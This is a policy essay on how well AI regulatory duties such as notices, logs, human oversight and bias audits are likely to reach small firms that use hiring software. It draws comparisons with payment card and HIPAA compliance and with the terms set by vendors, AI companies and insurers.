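Wright and colleagues did not report the size of the 391 employers. They took most of the names from the university's records of employers that had hired its 2021 and 2022 graduates, and added the country's top 100 internship providers. An employer qualified if it had hired at least two graduates, or one who had studied communication or information science. Most were presumably large or at least well staffed, and the jobs were mainly professional, so a small shop such as a florist would rarely be included.

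The study therefore can't provide a compliance rate for small firms, but it suggests an upper limit. In the 2014 survey of acquirers, 67% of the largest merchants complied with PCI DSS, against 39% of the smallest. If compliance with the AI law also falls with firm size, small employers that use covered software publish audits less often than the employers in the study. Small employers are also less likely to need an audit, because they use AI less.

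The researchers found no audits from employment agencies, although the law names them. The sample may have included very few agencies, so this is only weak evidence about firms like the 12-person recruitment agency.

The notices are better evidence about the role of cost. A notice can be one paragraph on a website, and an employer can write it once because it doesn't have to name a particular job. An audit requires an outside expert and the provider's data. If expense were the main obstacle, the students should have found far more notices than audits, but they found fewer. This is partly because some notices were emailed. The rest of the gap is probably due to employers who didn't know about the law or had decided that it didn't apply to them, and a cheaper audit would do little to change what either group does.

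Some employers complied by giving up the software. One told Consumer Reports that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. A small agency with two or three vacancies a year in the city would find it easier to read those applications by hand than to arrange an audit. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers ask whether they need the tools. They add that this may not reduce discrimination, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who take over.

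An agency that ranks CVs with a general chatbot would have the most trouble getting a bias audit. The chatbot's provider has no hiring records to pool and little reason to pay for an audit of a use it never advertised. The agency would have to hire an auditor itself for a tool that costs it a few dollars a month, and the audit would probably have to use test data.

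## Which AI duties are likely to reach small deployers

Most small deployers will probably keep logs, because their software will do it automatically, and perhaps half will tell people that they use AI. Many will appoint a human overseer who rarely changes a result, and almost none will report an incident. Firms that use a general chatbot will do much less.

No one now presses small deployers to meet AI safety duties the way acquiring banks are supposed to press small merchants to follow payment card rules. AI companies, software vendors, large customers and insurers all have some leverage over these firms, but vendors and insurers mostly use it to avoid paying for AI's mistakes.

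### Three questions about each duty

The earlier rules suggest that a duty is more likely to reach small firms if a supplier can build it into a product, an outsider can see that the firm has done it, and the firm itself loses money if it hasn't. Chip terminals did well on all three counts and reached 80% of US storefronts in under four years. The yearly card security form did poorly. An acquirer could see that the form had arrived but not whether it was true, and about 39% of small merchants complied. The risk analysis that HIPAA requires of medical practices did badly on all three counts, and auditors found an adequate one at 14% of the organisations they checked.

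Three cases chosen with hindsight can't prove a rule, and the figures cover different kinds of firms. Google switched 150 million people to two-step login, which also suggests that a supplier who does the whole job may not need outside help or penalties.

The forecasts below are for the end of 2029, two years after the EU's high-risk duties begin. They cover firms with fewer than 50 staff that are subject to the duty in question and use purpose-built software, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

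| Duty | Can a supplier build it in? | Can an outsider see it? | Does the firm lose if it skips it? | Forecast | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log keeping | Yes | Only the supplier | Rarely | Over 80% have the required records | 85% |
| Notice to affected people | Mostly | Yes, if it is public | Rarely | 40% to 70% give one | 60% |
| Following instructions | Partly | Only the supplier, in part | Rarely | Under 40% follow them fully | 65% |
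| Human oversight | Partly | Hardly | Rarely | Over 70% name an overseer; under 25% regularly check cases the software marked down | 70% |
| Incident reports | Partly | No | No, and reporting may cost it | Under one firm in 1,000 reports an incident in a year | 85% |
| Impact assessment | Partly | Only the regulator | Rarely | 10% to 35% have filed one | 55% |
| Independent audit | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes, if published | Rarely | Under 10% have published one | 70% |

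Firms do not regularly lose money by ignoring any of the seven duties. Colorado gives most firms 60 days to fix a violation, and an EU fine depends on an authority noticing the violation. No AI duty is therefore likely to reach small firms as well as chip terminals did unless the supplier does nearly all the work of complying.

A researcher could test most of these forecasts by drawing a random sample of small firms from vendors' customer lists, applying for jobs at those firms, and asking to see their records. This would avoid the problem in New York, where nobody knew which employers used the software. Vendors would have to share their lists, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it.

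### A sentence in the job advert

Ontario offers the best evidence that a notice can spread quickly. Since January 2026 the Canadian province has required employers with at least 25 staff to say in job adverts if they use AI to screen applicants. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, the share of Ontario adverts that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The average in nine other rich countries was 7%. Fear of punishment probably explains little of the rise. A company can be fined up to $100,000 for a first conviction and more for later ones, but *AI in hiring*, a legal column in Canadian HR Reporter, says regulators generally don't start with aggressive enforcement.

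Researchers found notices from only 4% of New York City employers with openings. Ontario requires a single sentence in the job advert, and its rule covers AI used anywhere in recruiting or screening. Many Ontario adverts add that people make the final decision, which a New York employer could treat as a reason not to post a notice.

In the Ontario figures, however, Indeed counts any advert that contains AI terms, including adverts for jobs that need AI skills and adverts that say the employer doesn't use AI. It also counts adverts, not employers, so a supermarket chain outweighs hundreds of small shops. Adverts for beauty and dental jobs barely changed, perhaps because many of those employers are too small for the rule to cover, or because they don't use AI. The data therefore show that a notice is easy for a company with a standard advert, but they show very little about a firm with 12 employees.

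The recruitment agency would be exempt in Ontario but not in Colorado, where it could comply by placing a prominent link near the application form. Its software could supply the wording. Ashby's *Product Specific Terms* describe an AI interviewer that shows each candidate a disclosure, which the employer can edit, and obtains consent before recording video. An agency that leaves this feature on has done much of what the law requires without thinking about it. Ashby adds that it "does not assume" the employer's legal obligations, so the agency is still at fault if the wording is wrong.

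### What the software can record and what it can't make people do

Log keeping is the easiest duty to automate. ADP, a large American payroll company, sells a tool that rates applicants against a job description. It keeps CVs and job descriptions for three years, according to ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026). That is long enough for Colorado, which requires three years, and the EU, which requires six months, but not for California, which requires four years. But the ratings aren't on ADP's list of stored data, and an agency that had to explain a rejection two years later would need them.

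It is harder for software to make a recruiter follow instructions. ADP's tool labels each applicant an excellent, good, fair or low match, but does not hide any applicants. ADP tells employers to treat the label as one factor among many, but the tool does not stop an agency from ignoring this and reading only the "excellent" applications.

ADP says its tool falls outside New York City's audit law if employers use it as ADP intends. An agency owner who reads this quickly could conclude that the agency needs no audit, although the way its recruiters work probably means it does.

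Recruiters may also overestimate how much they oversee. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI had often written the job requirements, interview scoring guides and candidate summaries they used to decide. The sample was small and may be unusual, since the researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and got 19 interviews that way.

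In a more direct test described in *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. Surati and colleagues describe what seems to be the same experiment and note that it included no HR professionals. Experienced recruiters might follow the AI less often, although the interviews also suggest that recruiters, especially junior ones, lose skill as they rely on AI.

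Suppose the agency fills 20 vacancies a year and leaves 270 applications unread each time. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 180 hours. Instead, the software could add ten randomly chosen low-ranked applications to each shortlist without showing the scores. Reading these would take 20 minutes a vacancy, or under seven hours a year, and recruiters would find out whether the software was missing good people. A vendor could easily build this feature, but showing customers the software's mistakes could hurt sales.

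### Duties that depend on discovering a problem

Incident reports will probably be the rarest. An agency can hardly detect unlawful bias from its own few vacancies, and if it did, it would have to report a breach that nobody else knew of. The provider would be a better source of reports because it has the data to spot the pattern.

The range of 10% to 35% for impact assessments is based on the 14% that HIPAA auditors found for risk analyses and the 39% for card security. A letting agent whose provider supplies a nearly finished form might do better.

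A supplier's audit can help a deployer, but only up to a point. ADP tested its tool on more than 48,000 CVs. The tool selected 83.4% of men and 81.2% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.974. The lowest ratio for any group was 0.948, for white women. Both are well above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.8.

But a test that selects four applicants in five leaves little room for a low ratio. ADP doesn't say what counted as selected, and the agency shortlists only one in ten. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the gaps in ADP's test would grow at the agency's stricter cut-off:

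| Group | Impact ratio in ADP's test | Estimated ratio if only the top 10% are shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| All women, compared with all men | 0.974 | 0.86 |
| White women, compared with Black men, the most selected group | 0.948 | 0.75 |

The assumption may be wrong, and these estimates don't show that ADP's tool is unfair. But they mean that one audit can't establish fairness for customers who use the same scores in different ways. ADP ran this test itself. ADP says outside auditors have reviewed the underlying algorithm and will test the tool after a pilot period.

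### AI companies and their terms of use

An acquirer has a contract with each merchant, sees its payments, can close its account, and may have to pay when the merchant has a breach. Every party that might press a small deployer to meet AI duties lacks at least one of these.

| Possible enforcer | What it asks of the small firm now | What it can see | What it can do | What it loses if the firm discriminates |
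|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, for comparison | Yearly proof of compliance | Payments and returned forms | Charge fees, close the account | Card networks' charges, unless it recovers them |
| AI company | Human review, and in some cases notice | Requests and answers | Suspend the account | Very little |
| Hiring software vendor | Sole responsibility for its own compliance | Ratings, and often what recruiters open | Change or withdraw features | Something, though its contract may pass the cost back |
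| Large customer | Whatever the contract says | Documents the firm hands over | Take its business elsewhere | Possibly a claim, if the job is its own |
| Insurer | Usually nothing specific to AI | Very little | Exclude AI claims | Claims it has not excluded |

AI companies' terms already resemble law a little. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for anyone who uses its Claude models to screen, rank or reject job candidates, or to rank rental applications. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before the firm acts on it, and the firm must tell the applicant that AI produced the recommendation. The rules are broader than in an earlier revision, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which applied them only when the output reached consumers and left out dealings between businesses.

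Anthropic's disclosure rule has a large gap because it exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the recommendation. A recruiter who asks Claude to rank 300 applicants has to tell them so, but one who asks for 300 summaries and ranks the applicants from those probably doesn't.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, but don't require them to tell the applicant.

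Both companies monitor how people use their products and can cut off a user who breaks the rules. They could notice that an agency had pasted in 300 CVs and asked for the best 30, but not whether a recruiter then read the other 270 or what the agency told the applicants. Hiring software that runs on OpenAI's models also passes some data back. Greenhouse's *Our Commitment to Innovation and Ethical AI* says OpenAI may keep the inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, partly to identify abuse. That might be long enough to notice a pattern, but too short to serve as the EU's six-month log.

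OpenAI knew more about the businesses that built on its models when it required developers to register their applications. It dropped that requirement in November 2022 and switched to monitoring. Customers now need its prior approval to use the models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, or to give others direct access to them. A vendor doesn't need approval just to build the models into its hiring software.

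An AI company also has little reason to look for careless recruiters, because it would lose a customer by cutting one off, and rejected applicants are unlikely to seek compensation from it.

Colorado's exclusion for chatbots depends partly on terms that forbid using the output in decisions such as hiring. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both allow this use with human review. The exclusion therefore gives AI companies an incentive to replace such safeguards with a ban, though recruiters who never read the terms would ignore either one.

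### Vendors that pass the responsibility down

Hiring software vendors are better placed than AI companies to help small deployers comply, but their contracts disclaim the most responsibility. Bullhorn (2026), which sells software to recruitment agencies, calls the customer the "Deployer, User and Employer" in the terms for its AI Screening Agent. The agency alone is responsible for its hiring decisions and for judging whether the output is accurate and unbiased, and it must cover Bullhorn's losses from claims about these matters. This reverses the payment card arrangement, in which an acquirer is responsible to the card networks for its merchants. Colorado's new law would probably void the indemnity where it made the agency pay for Bullhorn's own discrimination.

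Bullhorn can also change the terms without negotiation by posting a new version on its website. An agency that objects has ten business days to fill in a form. A 12-person firm is unlikely to be watching the website for changes, though it can subscribe to an email alert.

Greenhouse's *AI Terms* (2026) make customers of its hiring software responsible for notices and human oversight. They also bar customers covered by the EU's AI Act from using Greenhouse's AI features in any way that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes filtering job applications, one of the main tasks in hiring. Greenhouse may believe that its features do only the narrow tasks that the Act exempts, and it promises to cooperate if regulators disagree. Even so, a recruiter who relies on the AI to filter applicants could be breaking the contract as well as the law. Greenhouse's *Voice AI Terms* similarly leave the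 employer solely responsible for complying with laws on AI in hiring.

Software that runs on the vendor's servers normally records which applications a recruiter opens, so the vendor could warn the agency that nobody had opened an application outside the top 30 for six months. That would be a better check on human oversight than a questionnaire, because it would measure what the recruiters did. But a vendor that says its ratings are only one factor among many may prefer not to learn that its customers rely on them alone.

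Large platforms could in turn put pressure on vendors. Workable, which sells recruitment software through ADP's online marketplace, says it has agreed to the marketplace's AI principles on human oversight, monitoring, transparency and bias. ADP's position resembles that of a card network, since it sets conditions for many suppliers, who reach many small firms. It is unclear how thoroughly ADP checks whether suppliers comply.

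### Large customers

A small firm may first hear of AI rules from a client. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, separates duties that bind a firm directly from requirements that arrive through contracts, purchasing procedures and the policies of multinational groups. A bank that hires through the recruitment agency has a similar reason to ask how the agency picks candidates, and it can drop the agency without proving that anyone broke the law. By the end of 2029, far more small agencies will probably have answered questions about AI from clients than from regulators.

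However, the client can't see much more than the agency can. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that adopting a policy doesn't demonstrate compliance when another company controls the model, its training data and the evidence of its performance. The agency would probably forward its vendor's test results, such as ADP's favorable ratios, and the client would file them.

Clients may also ask for more than the law requires, as large defence contractors did. But letting agents and dental practices won't face this pressure, because their customers are mostly members of the public.

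### Insurers

Insurers could in theory require safeguards before they cover a firm's use of AI, but for now many are refusing to cover it. In July 2025 the organisation that writes standard American policy wording published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A year later, insurers had made 4,078 filings to use such exclusions, and 2,369 of these were already in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Nearly all the filings (3,955) concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

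The count comes from a company that sells insurance, and it measures filings, so it doesn't show how many small firms have the exclusion in their policy. But under the broadest wording, a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate, even if people did the rest of the job.

HSB, part of Munich Re, is moving the other way. In March 2026 it announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized firms. Other insurers would add the cover to their own policies once regulators approved it. It covers injuries, property damage and claims over advertising. HSB's announcement doesn't mention any safeguards that customers must adopt, or claims from rejected job applicants, which firms usually insure against under a separate policy.

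Like the chip card rule, an insurance exclusion makes the firm pay for its own mistakes, but it doesn't tell the owner what to buy to avoid the loss. An owner who finds the clause only after a claim can't respond in time.

### No single chain

The comparison with payment cards is weakest on control over supply. A florist can't take Visa cards without a company that answers to Visa, so the network can reach every merchant, but firms that use AI don't depend on a single network in this way. Of the 22 recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed, 14 mentioned ChatGPT, and 12 of those also mentioned a job site or specialist hiring product. One recruiter named Bullhorn, ChatGPT and LinkedIn. The study recruited only people who used generative AI, so it can't show how common this is among all recruiters. If a vendor switched off ranking for an agency because nobody there read the rejected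 applications, a recruiter could paste the CVs into another company's chatbot the same day.

The forecasts above are therefore too optimistic for firms that use general chatbots. Perhaps one in five or fewer will tell applicants that they use AI, because they have no template that includes a notice. Their only log may be a chat history that anyone in the office can delete, and hardly any will have an audit.

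### Removing the data and removing the decision

A florist who moved to a hosted payment page no longer held card numbers, so the duties and the risk shrank together.

A recruitment agency can reduce its duties too, by turning off the rankings and asking only for summaries, which Colorado's law and Anthropic's policy both largely exempt. But the summary may still determine whether an applicant is rejected. Surati and colleagues found that AI influenced hiring through this kind of preparatory work. If the summary leaves out an applicant's best job and the recruiter rejects the applicant as a result, the agency may owe no notice or review. A rule that rewards firms for avoiding scores could therefore reduce paperwork without making hiring fairer.

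### Who finds out

The counterfeited cards led Visa and Mastercard to Cisero's because they had all been used at that restaurant. Job applicants rejected by software leave no such trail. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains that software may reject someone who scores below a threshold before any recruiter looks at the application. The applicant then receives the same email as everyone else who was rejected.

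Notices would help only a little. An applicant who knows that an agency used AI still can't tell whether it treated people like them worse, because that requires comparing many applicants. A missing notice would be easier to prove than unequal treatment, if the applicant learned by other means that the agency used AI. Lawmakers could let applicants who got no notice claim a small fixed sum, which would be closer to a chargeback than any current AI duty. Under Colorado's law, only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules.

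### Where AI has the advantage over cards

Duties that fit into a software update could spread much faster than chip terminals did. Fuel stations waited years for new pumps, but a company that runs hiring software on its own servers can add a notice for every customer overnight.

Vendors can also remove safeguards quickly. Greenhouse reserves the right to change or withdraw its AI features at any time. Colorado will at least require developers to tell deployers about updates that materially affect the software's results. The EU's exemption for older software may discourage vendors from improving that software.

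AI may also make the paperwork quicker. A letting agent could ask a chatbot to explain the EU's rights assessment in plain language and draft it in an afternoon. Many small merchants who ignored the card standard said they didn't understand it, and such an explanation would have helped them.

The available tools are less useful than this suggests. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 online tools that tell firms what the Act requires of them. Only five covered deployers' duties, and only three covered the rights assessment. Many stopped where a firm would need evidence, since a few questions can't establish whether anyone reads the rejected applications. A chatbot would have the same problem, because it could write a convincing account of human oversight for an agency that has none. Regulators would then receive more forms without learning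 more about whether firms comply.

Many small merchants had never heard of the card standard, so they would not have asked for an explanation of it. A chatbot, unlike a card terminal, could tell a firm about a rule at the moment it applies. When a recruiter asks it to rank CVs, for example, its reply could include a note that the law may require the agency to tell applicants about this, along with a sentence to paste into the job advert. AI companies could add such reminders quickly, and they would probably help small firms more than the usage policies the companies already publish.

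### Exempting small firms

Lawmakers have three broad choices, and the simplest is to exempt small firms. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, reports in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate. The evidence from payment cards and medical practices gives their argument some support. If most small firms ignore a duty, the few that comply bear the cost, and the people it is meant to protect gain little. Ontario exempts the smallest employers, and Colorado's 2024 act would have excused them from its heaviest duties.

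The best objection to exempting firms by headcount is that staff numbers are a poor measure of how many people a firm affects. The agency has 12 staff, but software lets it judge 6,000 applicants a year, 300 for each of 20 vacancies. An exemption based on the number of applicants would fit the harm better, although firms would have to count them.

Colorado's second law instead gives firms of every size the same short list of duties. This avoids arguments about size but also lets large companies skip assessments they could easily afford.

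### Putting the duty on providers

The case for making the provider responsible is that it built the software, has data from all its customers, and can fix a fault once for everyone. There are also far fewer providers than deployers to inspect. Safer payment equipment and Google's login change both support this approach. The risk is that the provider's work goes unchecked, as happened when Visa moved part of the job to certified till installers and then didn't check their work.

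However, a provider can't control what an agency does with the score. ADP's test may be accurate and still be poor evidence about an agency that reads only one application in ten. Providers can also avoid responsibility by forbidding the use, as Greenhouse's terms do for high-risk uses in the EU, and a chatbot company may never have intended its product to rank applicants at all. A provider-only rule would then cover specialist products but miss recruiters who rank applicants with general chatbots, so agencies might switch to chatbots to save money. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making a provider responsible for any use that it can see happening often, regardless of its terms.

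### Keeping the duty on deployers, with help and inspection

Only the agency can decide to read the rejected applications, and only its recruiters can reconsider a decision, which is a good reason to leave some duties with them. Britain has moved in this direction. Its law now makes automated hiring decisions easier, but employers must explain the logic and consequences of the processing and let candidates object and get a human review. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a brief mention in a general privacy notice is unlikely to be enough. Clear guidance like this costs a regulator little and answers questions that a small firm would otherwise take to a lawyer.

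Inspections would probably reach few small deployers. Colorado's legislature assumed that its AI law would need four-tenths of one full-time post, or about 800 hours a year. If checking a firm took one working day, and the official did nothing else, that would cover 100 firms a year. If 10,000 small firms in the state used covered software, which is only a guess, each would be inspected about once every 100 years. A regulator with so little time would do better to inspect the few dozen vendors whose products those firms use, and use the remaining time to check a random sample of deployers.
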